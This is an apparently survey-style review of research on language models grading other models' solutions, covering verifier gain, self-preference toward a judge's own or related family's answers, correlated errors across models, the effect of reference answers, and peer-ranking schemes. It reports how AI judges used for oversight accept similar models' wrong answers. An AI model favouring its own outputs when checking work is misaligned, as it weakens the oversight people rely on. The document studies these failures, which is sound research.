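A judge can also make the same mistakes as the model it grades, in which case it will probably accept the wrong answers. A judge from another developer might therefore catch more errors than an equally able one from the model's own developer.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, looked for this effect in 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their nine datasets do not include MATH500, but two are mathematical (GSM8K and 963 problems from past AIME competitions). The others are Sudoku, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication and four tests of factual or everyday knowledge. The judges saw no answer key and reasoned in writing before each verdict.

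Most of the results concern the 21 models that developers trained to follow instructions or to reason at length. The other 16 are base models, which have only learned to continue text. Each judge graded its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families. The four "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, yet a Qwen2.5 judge grading one of them counts as cross-family. This probably makes other families look more like the judge's own than they are.

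### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues rate a judge by how much it would improve the evaluatee's answers. Their measure, verifier gain, is precision minus the evaluatee's task accuracy. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, as in the earlier calculation for a judge used as a filter. The difference simplifies to

gain = p(1 − p)·J / reported pass rate,

where p is again the evaluatee's task accuracy and J is TPR + TNR − 1. A judge that accepts right and wrong solutions equally often has a J of 0 and no gain. The gain also can't exceed 1 − p, the share of answers that were wrong to begin with.

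A judge can be highly accurate and have almost no gain, as in the first column of this invented example:

| | Strong evaluatee | Weak evaluatee |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy (p) | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| TPR | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| TNR | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Judge accuracy | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.907 | 0.727 |
| Verifier gain | 0.7 points | 32.7 points |

Out of 1,000 solutions by the strong evaluatee, the judge removes only 10 of the 100 wrong ones, along with 18 correct ones.

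To see whether gain predicts real improvement, Lu and colleagues tested all 144 judge-evaluatee pairings of twelve smaller models. The evaluatee wrote up to ten solutions, stopping when the judge accepted one. If the judge accepted none, the last solution counted. Predicted and actual gains were correlated, much more strongly with ten attempts than with three, which makes sense because the measure assumes unlimited attempts.

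The correlation shows that gain is useful for comparing pairs of models, but the improvement it predicts can be far from the actual one. Suppose an evaluatee always solves 50 of 100 problems and never solves the rest, and a judge accepts every correct answer and a random 20% of wrong ones. In one pass, the judge accepts 50 correct answers and about 10 wrong ones, so precision is 83% and the gain is 33 points. But if the evaluatee retries each problem until the judge accepts an answer, the judge eventually accepts a wrong answer to each of the other 50 problems, so accuracy stays at 50% and the actual improvement is zero.

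### Grading oneself, relatives and strangers

Judges that solved more problems were more accurate overall, as in the earlier experiments. But they accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and a slightly smaller share from other families. Gains were smallest when models graded themselves and largest when they graded models from other families. Better solvers gained no more from self-grading than worse ones, and Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the strongest families, gained almost nothing from it.

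Lu and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards solutions that resemble the judge's own. Part of the pattern would appear even without this bias, because when a model grades itself, a better judge is also a better evaluatee, and Zhou and colleagues found that nearly all judges are worse at catching the errors of strong evaluatees.

Gain also depends directly on p. For example, a judge might have a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.6 regardless of which model wrote the solution. If it solves 90% of the problems itself, its gain from self-grading is 5 points, while its gain from grading other models that solve 50% is 19 points. Self-grading gains less here only because the judge's own solutions leave less room for improvement.

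A better comparison would keep the evaluatee the same and change the judge. For example, a researcher could check whether Qwen3-14B accepts more of Qwen3-8B's errors than an equally able judge from another family does. Averages over different evaluatees can't show this. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) addresses a similar concern, that a strong judge's own failures may be subtler than other models'. In that paper, comparing only models of similar ability reduced self-preference in some cases but never removed it.

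Lu and colleagues also compared the base and trained versions of the Qwen models. Training raised task accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. The trained judges rejected fewer correct solutions but accepted more of their own wrong answers. Their gain from self-grading fell, while their gain on other families' solutions rose, especially for Qwen3. Some of the fall in self-grading gain again occurred because the trained Qwen3 models had far fewer errors left to remove.

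Gains were also larger on Sudoku, logic puzzles, GSM8K and AIME than on tests of knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. This fits the idea that some solutions are easier to check than to find, although self-grading brought little gain on any task.

### Models that already check their work

Lu and colleagues suggest that another reason Qwen3 and DeepSeek gain so little from grading themselves is that they already check their work while solving, so a separate check might just repeat the earlier one. The researchers searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". These appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

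A phrase like "let me check" doesn't show that the check finds anything. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined such checks in solutions by eight reasoning models to problems from five collections, including MATH500. They marked each point where a model reached a candidate answer. Over 90% of the passages after the first candidate answer only confirmed the previous answer, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

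Two of these models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek's 7B version of Qwen, were also in Lu and colleagues' study. Their self-checks probably don't remove many errors that a second check would have caught. It seems more likely that they overlook the same mistake both times. But Kang and colleagues count only what happens after a first complete answer, so the models may correct more mistakes before reaching one.

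### Similar wording

Lu and colleagues also measured similarity directly, using the twelve models from the resampling test. An embedding model turned each solution into a list of numbers, giving similar texts similar lists. For each pair of models, the similarity score was the average cosine similarity between their solutions to the same problems. There were 24 same-family pairs and 108 cross-family pairs.

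In both groups, judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Across families, gain clearly fell as similarity rose, but gains within families were too small to show a strong relation. The evaluatee's strength could again explain this. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models both reason at length, so their solutions probably resemble each other. Both families are also strong, which makes their errors harder to catch.

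The second measure was how predictable the evaluatee's text was to the judge. Lu and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the probabilities that the judge assigned to each token of the text. Some texts, such as Llama 3's short, conventional solutions, are easy for almost any model to predict, so they subtracted each evaluatee's average across all judges.

Acceptance of wrong answers also rose with this measure (slope 0.24 within families and 0.46 across them). The gain fell across families (−0.18) but rose slightly within them (+0.04), although the paper describes the results as agreeing with those from embeddings. This measure gives better evidence than embeddings because the subtraction also removes most of the effect of the evaluatee's strength. But it doesn't remove differences between judges, so a judge that predicts all text well and accepts most solutions would contribute to the same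 slope.

### Similar mistakes

Two models can write differently and still make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are on multiple-choice questions. Simple agreement is a poor measure of this because two accurate models often agree just by being right.

For each question, Goel and colleagues multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. The agreement expected from independent models is

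a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × the average of 1/(k − 1),

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and k is the number of options. The similarity score is

(observed − expected)/(1 − expected).

Similarity is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that agree completely. For example, two models that each assign all their probability to one of ten options and are right 80% of the time have an expected agreement of 0.644. If they agree on 80% of the questions, their similarity is 0.44.

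Goel and colleagues then had nine judges grade, without an answer key, 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions. They measured similarity and accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The share of a model's answers that a judge accepted had an average correlation of 0.84 with the similarity between the two. After they adjusted for the evaluatee's accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice versions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

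The adjustment is imperfect because multiple-choice accuracy only roughly indicates how many free-text answers were right. Similarity to a capable judge is also a sign of ability, so some of the remaining correlation may reflect better answers. Goel and colleagues say they have not established a causal effect, which would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

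*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure, the rate at which two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It applied this measure to existing multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
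| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models that shared neither a developer nor an architecture still gave the same wrong answer on roughly 40% of the questions they both got wrong. Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to this agreement, and sharing an architecture added 7.6, so using a judge from another family avoids only a small part of the overlap.

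Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on wrong answers, even after accounting for developer and architecture. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models when they compared each one with models of similar accuracy from other developers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of leading judges from different companies correlated at 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini judges. For the strongest models, choosing a judge from another developer may therefore help very little.

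Models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options attract all of them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that agreement depends on the number of possible answers and on how attractive the wrong ones are. On open questions like those in MATH500, two models that err independently would rarely give the same wrong answer, but shared mistakes still occur. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six science problems on which four models all gave the same answer and it was marked wrong. In two cases the answer was right but in an unexpected format, and in the others the models had failed for the same reason.

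### The effect of shared mistakes on a score

Kim and colleagues also used each judge's own answers as the answer key. Under this rule, the evaluatee's score is too high by

(share of questions where both give the same wrong answer) − (share where only the evaluatee is right).

Suppose that on 100 questions the judge gets 80 right and the evaluatee 60, and that both are wrong on 15. Then the evaluatee alone is right on five. If the two give the same wrong answer to a third of the 15, the errors cancel and the evaluatee gets the correct score of 60. If they agree on 60% of the 15, as on HELM, the score is 64.

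In Kim and colleagues' data, judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own family, and underrated models that were more accurate. The judges never read the evaluatees' reasoning, so the style of that reasoning can't have caused this pattern.

### Familiar reasoning or the same mistakes

Judges accept more wrong answers from similar models. This may be because they are biased towards reasoning that looks like their own, or because they make the same mistake when they work through the problem. Lu and colleagues favour the first explanation, but their measures don't separate the two, because a judge will also find a wrong solution predictable if it would have written the same one itself.

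The evidence for shared mistakes is stronger, though some of it comes from other subjects. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six models judged 20,394 wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written each one. The analysis controlled for how lenient each judge was and how easily each model's errors were accepted, so it avoids the main weakness of Lu and colleagues' comparison. The odds that a judge accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own.

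Jin and colleagues also had the models answer again without seeing their first answer. In 79% of cases, the models gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one. A judge that checked answers by solving the problem again would therefore accept most of its own errors, regardless of how they were written. The figure may be lower in mathematics, because some of the medical questions have only two possible answers.

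*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models' success at correcting an error depends on whose error it appears to be. Tsui placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. Fourteen models without special reasoning training were on average 64.5% less successful at correcting the errors in their own replies. This difference can't explain Lu and colleagues' results, because their prompt presented every solution as a student's answer, including the judge's own. When Tsui presented models' naturally occurring errors as the user's, the models still caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models apparently couldn't recognise most of these errors, whether the errors were presented as their own or the user's.

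Familiar wording may still add to the effect. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes the causes of self-preference as contested, and one proposed cause is that judges favour text they find predictable.

An experiment could separate the explanations by varying the mistake and the wording independently. The researcher would first have the judge solve each problem many times to learn which wrong answers it tends to give. The researcher would then collect wrong solutions to the same problems, some with the judge's usual wrong answer and some with a different one. Another model would rewrite each solution both in the judge's style and in an unfamiliar style, without changing the steps or the error. If judges trust familiar reasoning, the style should affect how often they accept a given mistake. If shared mistakes are the cause, acceptance should depend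 on the mistake and hardly at all on the style.

The clearest test of familiarity would use problems that the judge solves every time, because the judge would then have no mistakes in common with the solutions it grades. The experiment would also need correct solutions in both styles, since a judge might accept any solution in its own style. The replacement test by Roytburg and colleagues covers part of this design when it uses only solutions with the same wrong answer as the judge's own. They report that this version agreed with their main results, though with larger standard errors. It did not vary the wording separately.

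## Experiments that change what the judge knows

A judge may accept a wrong solution because it cannot solve the problem, or because it can but fails to use that ability when it reads another model's work. Researchers can separate these two failures by keeping the solutions fixed and changing what the judge knows.

### Two hundred questions with expert answers

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had six models answer 200 questions, and five of the six then graded the answers. Forty of the questions come from the mathematics and reasoning parts of MT-Bench. One asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). Another, as it appears in the *No Free Labels* data, asks for f(2) when f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14. The other 160 questions are new and cover business and finance. Many need calculation, from simple addition to financial formulas, but some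 test only knowledge, such as the accounting rules for leases. The results combine both groups of questions, with just over a quarter of the pairs coming from MT-Bench.

Three people labelled each answer as correct or incorrect, using a reference solution that a human had written or corrected. GPT-4 had written MT-Bench's 40 original references, and 15 of them were wrong or inconsistent. In the triangle problem, for example, it wrote 3 instead of −3 and got an area of 0 instead of 3.

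The judges graded the same answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, and with the human reference. The table gives their agreement with the human labels on one-correct pairs as Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It separates questions the judge had answered correctly ("solved") from those it had answered incorrectly ("failed"). If the correct answer comes first in half of the pairs, κ equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so a κ of 0.78 means the judge chose correctly 89% of the time.

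| Judge | Solved, no reference | Solved, own answer | Solved, human reference | Failed, no reference | Failed, own answer | Failed, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
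| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o chose correctly in about 89% of pairs on questions it had solved and 65% on questions it had failed. Phi-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 46%, no better than guessing. With the human reference, accuracy on the failed questions rose to 92% for GPT-4o and 88% for Phi-4. The judges compared the same answers with and without the reference, so their earlier errors can't have come mainly from trouble reading or comparing them. The judges didn't know the right answer and couldn't find the flaw without it.

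The design probably exaggerates the effect. If Krumdick and colleagues used every possible combination, a judge that had failed a question saw its own wrong answer in at least a fifth of the pairs, so self-preference would lower its score. The annotators were also told to grade as if the human reference were correct, so a judge given that reference could apply the same standard. In one finance question about a loan-to-value ratio, the reference first subtracts a 5% stake from the appraised value and gets 34.5%, whereas plain division gives 33.3%. A judge that accepts 33.3% may be using a different convention.

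For answers graded one at a time, κ can't be compared directly between solved and failed questions, because it depends on the share of answers that are correct. A judge with a TPR and TNR of 0.9 has a κ of 0.80 if half the answers are correct, but only 0.59 if 90% are. This may be why GPT-4o, given the human reference, had a lower κ on questions it had solved (0.59) than on those it had failed (0.81). Each judge's gain from the human reference on failed questions is safer evidence, because the answers are the same with and without it. On the questions GPT-4o had failed, its κ rose from 0.16 without the reference to 0.81 with it.

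### The judge's own answer, and a wrong one

Giving a judge its own answer as a reference raised accuracy on questions it had solved, from about 84% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 89% to 93% for GPT-4o. The judges could have worked out these answers themselves, so without a reference they made some errors on questions they were able to solve. Part of the gain may come from simply matching text, because one of the two answers in a pair could be identical to the reference.

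On questions the judge had failed, giving it its own answer as a reference did not help. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 65% to 58%, which could be due to chance. Krumdick and colleagues also found that judges favoured their own answers more when given their own reference than when given none, and that the human reference reduced this bias.

A wrong reference made judges reject many correct answers, but a random, unrelated one did not, so a nearly right reference can do more harm than a useless one. The prompt told the judges that the reference was always correct, and a judge that followed this instruction would have rejected almost everything. The judges still accepted some answers, mostly because they wrongly concluded that the answer and the reference agreed. GPT-4o sometimes overruled the reference deliberately. In one case, it pointed out that the reference had swapped the definitions of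 two retirement products and accepted the correct answer.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines this conflict on general questions rather than mathematics. Judges graded less accurately when the reference contradicted their own knowledge. The loss almost disappeared when the researchers substituted a reference that matched that knowledge, so the judges could follow the grading procedure but had been favoring their own knowledge over the reference. A reference therefore doesn't fully replace the judge's knowledge, although a judge that cannot solve a problem has little basis for rejecting a wrong reference.

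References that GPT-4o wrote and humans checked worked nearly as well as the human-written ones. A reference seems to need to be correct, but not to be written by a human.

### Grading by solving

*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, provides weak evidence that models can check work they could not have produced. Three models graded the individual steps of their own solutions. For each model, the share of verdicts that matched human labels was higher than the share of steps that were correct. But a judge that accepted every step would already match that share, and a judge can beat it just by rejecting more wrong steps than correct ones.

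Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, start from the opposite assumption, that a judge without a key has to solve the problem again. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who measured self-preference on MATH500.) They define two quantities:

- Competence, c, is the probability that the judge's own solution is correct while it is grading. They estimate it by having the judge answer the questions itself, without the key.
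- Discriminability is the probability that the judge gives a random correct answer a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Statisticians call this the AUC. It is 0.5 for a judge that guesses.

In their model, the judge accepts an answer if it matches its own. It therefore accepts correct answers at a rate of c. If there are k possible answers and the judge's mistakes fall evenly on the wrong ones, it accepts wrong answers at a rate of (1 − c)/(k − 1). For a yes-or-no verdict the AUC equals balanced accuracy, so

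AUC = ½[1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)].

This AUC is above 0.5 only if c is greater than 1/k, the success rate of random guessing. With open answers, as on MATH500, two independent mistakes almost never produce the same answer, and the formula becomes (1 + c)/2. Chenle Chen and colleagues treat these values as upper limits because random scoring errors and mistakes shared with the model being evaluated both lower the AUC.

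Zhou and colleagues' approximate figures for mathematics can serve as a test:

| Problems | Judge | Task accuracy | Upper limit, (1 + c)/2 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Hard | Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Medium | A mid-range judge | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Medium | Qwen3-32B | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The limit holds in every row, but the better solver falls further short of it. Shared mistakes can explain only part of this. Even if the judge's wrong answers always matched the evaluatee's, the model would predict a balanced accuracy of c, which is 0.80 in the last row. That is only slightly above the observed 0.75, but the model also fails on easy problems, where it predicts that Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B would both grade almost perfectly, while their actual scores differ by 0.1.

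Judges therefore seem to have trouble grading hard problems because they can't always solve them. On easy problems, at least some judges seem to lose accuracy because they don't use their ability to solve them. This second failure matters more for current models on MATH500.

### The same judge on two tasks

Chenle Chen and colleagues tested their idea on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first was research-level mathematics, far harder than MATH500, with five options per question. The second was GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate science questions with four options each. Claude Haiku wrote the answers. Random guessing would give a competence of 20% on the mathematics and 25% on GPQA-Diamond.

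| Judge | Competence, mathematics | AUC, mathematics | Competence, GPQA | AUC, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 27% | 0.46 | 63% | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 8% | 0.31 | 73% | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 14% | 0.45 | 37% | 0.48 |
| Qwen-7B | 21% | 0.32 | 26% | 0.55 |
| MiMo-7B | 11% | 0.57 | 42% | 0.47 |

The contrast was sharpest for V4-flash, a reasoning model, which separated right from wrong answers fairly well on GPQA but not on mathematics. Differences between judges cannot explain this gap, because the same model judged both tasks, though the tasks differ in more than the judge's competence. MiMo-7B solved 42% of GPQA, which is above the guessing rate, but still graded at chance, so some competence at a task is not enough to grade it well.

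V4-flash's AUC of 0.31 on mathematics means that it tended to score wrong answers above correct ones, although the paper describes these results as near random. Shared mistakes could cause this in principle, but by the formula for them, V4-flash would have to reach the evaluatee's wrong answer 46% of the time, and it finished only a quarter of the problems when it attempted them itself. A few unusual questions may be responsible, since the answers include repeated attempts at the same questions.

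An AUC over all answers can also be too high. A judge that gave higher scores on easy questions without reading the answers would do better than chance, because easy questions have more correct answers. Comparing only answers to the same question removes this effect. This change lowered Claude Sonnet's AUC from 0.86 to 0.74 on a third task, factual questions with open answers, while the result on mathematics stayed at chance.

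### Unfinished answers

Reasoning models often use up their token limit before they give an answer. V4-flash's accuracy on GPQA is 94.8% if only finished answers count, but 73.0% if unfinished ones count as wrong. For Claude Sonnet, the figures are 84.0% and 62.6%.

The diagnosis depends on whether competence includes questions on which the model ran out of space. Without them, V4-flash's competence on GPQA is 94.8% and its upper limit is an AUC of about 0.97, so its actual 0.76 would suggest that it makes poor use of its problem-solving ability when judging answers. With them, its competence is 73.0% and the limit is 0.82, and most of its errors can be attributed to questions it couldn't solve. Chenle Chen and colleagues prefer to include these questions because models tend to run out of space on the ones they find hardest, so leaving them out inflates competence.

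That rule has its own problem on the mathematics task, where V4-flash left 75% of the questions unfinished. Comparing its 8% score with the 20% expected from guessing means little, because a guesser would finish every question. About a third of the answers it finished were correct, and the 8% is a lower bound on what it could solve with more space.

Under the model, Claude Haiku's 54% accuracy on GPQA should limit its AUC as a judge to 0.69, but it reached 0.79. Differences in difficulty between questions may have inflated this figure, because there was only one answer per question. The higher AUC would also be expected if reading a worked answer helps a judge reach the right one. The model leaves out quick checks, such as testing the units or a single step of a proof, which some MATH500 solutions allow.

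In a small trial, judges also decided which revisions to an agent's written instructions to keep. On the mathematics task, the agent's final accuracy was 23.8% when a judge chose the revisions, 35.0% when they were chosen at random and 36.3% when they were chosen using the answer key. Each method was run only twice, and using the answer key hardly beat choosing at random, but the judge did worse than random choice in both runs.

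### Weaknesses that an average hides

A developer also can't infer from a judge's competence which kinds of error it will miss. Li and colleagues split judge accuracy into eight conditions. Four concern the type of error (a false fact, a reversed logical relation, an overclaim or an omitted condition). Three test whether the judge still chooses correctly when the style, length or order of the answers changes, and the last tests whether its explanation supports its verdict. GPT-4o planted the errors in answers to 2,092 questions, including 356 GSM8K word problems, and the results pool these with law, medicine and other subjects.

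Omissions are the most relevant condition for mathematics, since GPT-4o's mistake in the primes problem was a missing case. On 139 especially hard pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of seven judges overall, at 76.3%, but it was right on only 36.7% of the 30 pairs with an omission. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini did best on those, at 56.7% and 51.7%, although they were among the weakest overall. Li and colleagues conclude that overall accuracy doesn't predict sensitivity to omissions. However, guessing would score 50% and the margins of error are about 15 points, so the data don't show that any of the seven could detect omissions on these pairs.

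The order of the answers has a clearer effect. On JudgeBench, whose 350 answer pairs include some on mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct answer in both orders 86.8% of the time, GPT-4o 51.1% and Llama-3.3-70B 36.8%. A judge that guessed each time would do so for 25% of pairs.

When judges chose correctly on the planted errors, they had usually found the error. Another model read 100 explanations of correct verdicts from each of the seven judges and found that 622 of the 700 identified the planted error. So these judges check solutions to some extent, at least when the error is an isolated change to an otherwise correct answer.

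### With a key and without one

A weak judge with the answer key can grade better than a much stronger one without it. In Krumdick and colleagues' single-answer test, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references agreed more closely with the annotators than GPT-4o did with its own answers as references (κ of 0.63 against 0.52).

Such figures, like those for Laddha and colleagues' small judges, come from judges that had the correct answer, so they are weak evidence of how a judge will grade problems that have no key. A developer who wants to measure that should hide the key from the judge and use it only to score the verdicts. The developer should also report results separately for problems the judge solves and problems it fails, because a high average can come almost entirely from the first group. For example, GPT-4o's pairwise accuracy of 89% on questions it solved would be a poor guide to its accuracy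 on problems it mostly can't solve.

Krumdick and colleagues recommend that people at least check the references they give to a judge, even if a model writes them. Checking takes less work than writing solutions from scratch, but someone still has to establish the correct answer to every problem. Statistical correction needs true labels for only a sample, although the theorem by Dorner and colleagues limits how much labeling this saves when the model being evaluated is strong.

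## Rankings and answers built from models' verdicts on one another

Several research groups have tried to do without true labels by having a pool of models grade one another and combining the verdicts. The combined verdicts can be used to rank the models or to choose the best answer to each problem, and a judge that is good enough for ranking may be too weak for choosing answers.

Suppose model A solves 80% of 500 problems and model B solves 60%, independently. Both are right on 240 problems, only A on 160 and only B on 60. A judge picks the correct solution in 70% of the 220 pairs with one correct solution, regardless of which model wrote it. On those pairs it picks A about 130 times and B about 90 times, so it almost always ranks A above B, although 66 of its verdicts are wrong. But a developer who keeps whichever solution the judge picks gets 240 + 154 = 394 right answers, six fewer than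 by always using A. The judge would have to be right on 73% of these pairs to match A.

A ranking combines verdicts across many problems, so wrong verdicts mostly cancel out, provided that they don't systematically favour the weaker model. They don't cancel out this way when the verdicts are used to choose an answer to a single problem.

### Learning which judges to trust

*PiCO* (Ning, Yang and colleagues, 2025) weights models' votes on the assumption that better models are also better judges. Every model in the pool answers a set of open-ended questions. Randomly chosen models then compare pairs of anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Each vote carries its judge's weight, between 0 and 1, and a model's score is the total weight of the votes its answers won. PiCO adjusts the weights to maximise their correlation with the models' scores, so that the highest-scoring models also have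 the most influential votes. It then removes the lowest-scoring judge and repeats the process until it has removed 60% of the judges.

The pool had 15 models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo down to much weaker ones such as Dolly-12B. The questions came from three collections of chat prompts, with no separate result for mathematics. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's ranking and one based on human preferences:

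| Method | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiCO | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Majority vote of the pool | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 as the only judge | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Ning and colleagues also tested their assumption directly by setting the weights according to the human ranking. This raised the correlation by only 0.01 or 0.02 over equal weights, while reversing the weights lowered it by 0.04 to 0.08. Better models were therefore better judges on average, but not by much. The learned weights improved the ranking much more, probably because they gave the weak judges almost no weight rather than just less.

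Consistency between weights and scores doesn't guarantee that either is right. For example, two pairs of models might each always prefer their own pair's answers to the other's. Whichever pair has all the weight then also has the highest scores, and the correlation is perfect. In mathematics, a mistake that several models share could create a group that favors its own answers in this way.

### Consensus rankings

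In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) weighted all judges equally. Three versions of GPT-4o and three Claude models answered the same questions, and each then ranked all six anonymous answers, including its own. For each question, the Kemeny–Young method finds the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the judges' pairwise preferences. If three judges rank three answers A-B-C, A-C-B and B-C-A, the consensus is A-B-C, which contradicts three of their nine preferences. Averaging the consensus rankings over all questions gives the final order.

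On GSM8K, the final order correlated at 0.941 with Chatbot Arena's mathematics ranking, which comes from human votes. Ranking the six models by their accuracy on the problems gave a correlation of 0.319. The paper's text reports a similar advantage on every benchmark, but its table shows the accuracy ranking slightly ahead on MMLU, at 0.932 to 0.919.

The GSM8K result could arise even if the models recognised correct mathematics no better than the answer key did. Models this strong solve most of GSM8K, so a few problems can decide their ranking by accuracy. Human voters also reward clear explanations, and the judges may favour them too. The correlations are also imprecise because they rest on only six models. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.99 for the first correlation and from −0.66 to 0.90 for the second.

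Agreement on individual questions was much weaker. On a general set of questions that GPT-4 wrote for the study, the consensus for a single question had an average correlation of 0.37 with the human ranking, and for a quarter of the questions the correlation was −0.21 or lower. Some disagreement is expected, because the best model overall doesn't give the best answer every time. The high correlations for whole datasets are therefore weak evidence that the top-ranked answer to any one problem is right.

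Gao and colleagues report that the consensus greatly reduces the effect of self-preference, since a model's vote for itself is only one of six. The remaining effect was small but could still change the ranking. On a set of synthetic mathematics problems, the newest GPT-4o had an average place of 2.25 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.37. Without the self-votes, the averages were 2.51 and 2.33, so Claude came first.

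### An exam for judges

Another approach is to exclude bad judges before they vote. An earlier method called PRE tests candidates against human annotations, then takes a weighted combination of the verdicts of those that pass. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-PRE*, replaced the human annotations with three automatic tests:

- **Consistency:** the candidate must usually give the same verdict after two answers swap places.
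- **Pertinence:** it must usually prefer a plain answer to the question over a well-written answer to a slightly different question.
- **Self-confidence:** it must be more confident when comparing a strong model's answer with a weak one's than when comparing answers by two strong models.

Junjie Chen and colleagues tried this on summaries, open questions and dialogue, with 100 prompts of each kind and answers from seven models. Auto-PRE agreed with human preferences in 74.6% of pairwise comparisons for summaries, 78.2% for open questions and 81.6% for dialogue, slightly more often than PRE with its human exam (74.2%, 78.0% and 80.9%). GPT-4, a member of the panel, agreed in 73.7%, 78.2% and 80.9% when judging alone, so using the whole panel raised agreement by less than one point.

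The exam was not tried on mathematics, where it would probably miss a judge's most important weakness. None of its three tests requires the judge to find an error in a relevant, well-written answer, so a judge that accepts any coherent solution could pass all three.

### Choosing the best of four solutions

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!*, used peer verdicts to choose answers. In their method, LLM-PeerReview, four models with seven or eight billion parameters each solve a problem and then score all four solutions, on a scale of 1 to 3 for MATH. Each judge sees the solutions in overlapping groups of three, in both forward and reverse order, and so gives every solution six scores. The basic version keeps the solution with the highest average score.

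A weighted version uses a statistical model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. For each judge, it estimates how often the judge gives each score to solutions that deserve a 1, a 2 or a 3. The deserved scores are unknown, so the method first estimates them from the plain averages. It then uses those scores to estimate each judge's rates, uses the rates to re-estimate the scores, and repeats until the estimates settle. The model assumes that judges err independently among solutions that deserve the same score. If several judges make the same mistake and rate a wrong solution highly, their agreement counts as strong evidence that it is right.

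On 400 MATH problems, the basic version chose a correct solution 69.5% of the time and the weighted version 71.0%. Zhijun Chen and colleagues emphasize the comparison with Smoothie-Global, an earlier method that uses no labels and picks one model for the whole dataset. Smoothie-Global scored 59.8%, the same as Qwen2-7B, so it evidently picked that model, which was the second best. Always using the best model, Qwen2.5-7B, would have given 69.3%, about seven fewer correct solutions than the weighted version. Matching the best model without knowing which one it is can still be useful, but the judges added little beyond that.

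The results for single judges also go against the idea that better solvers are better judges:

| Model | Task accuracy | Accuracy when it alone chooses, three solutions at a time | Accuracy when it alone chooses, one solution at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.3% | 66.2% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 59.8% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.3% | 68.8% | 56.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 26.5% | 66.4% | 57.3% |

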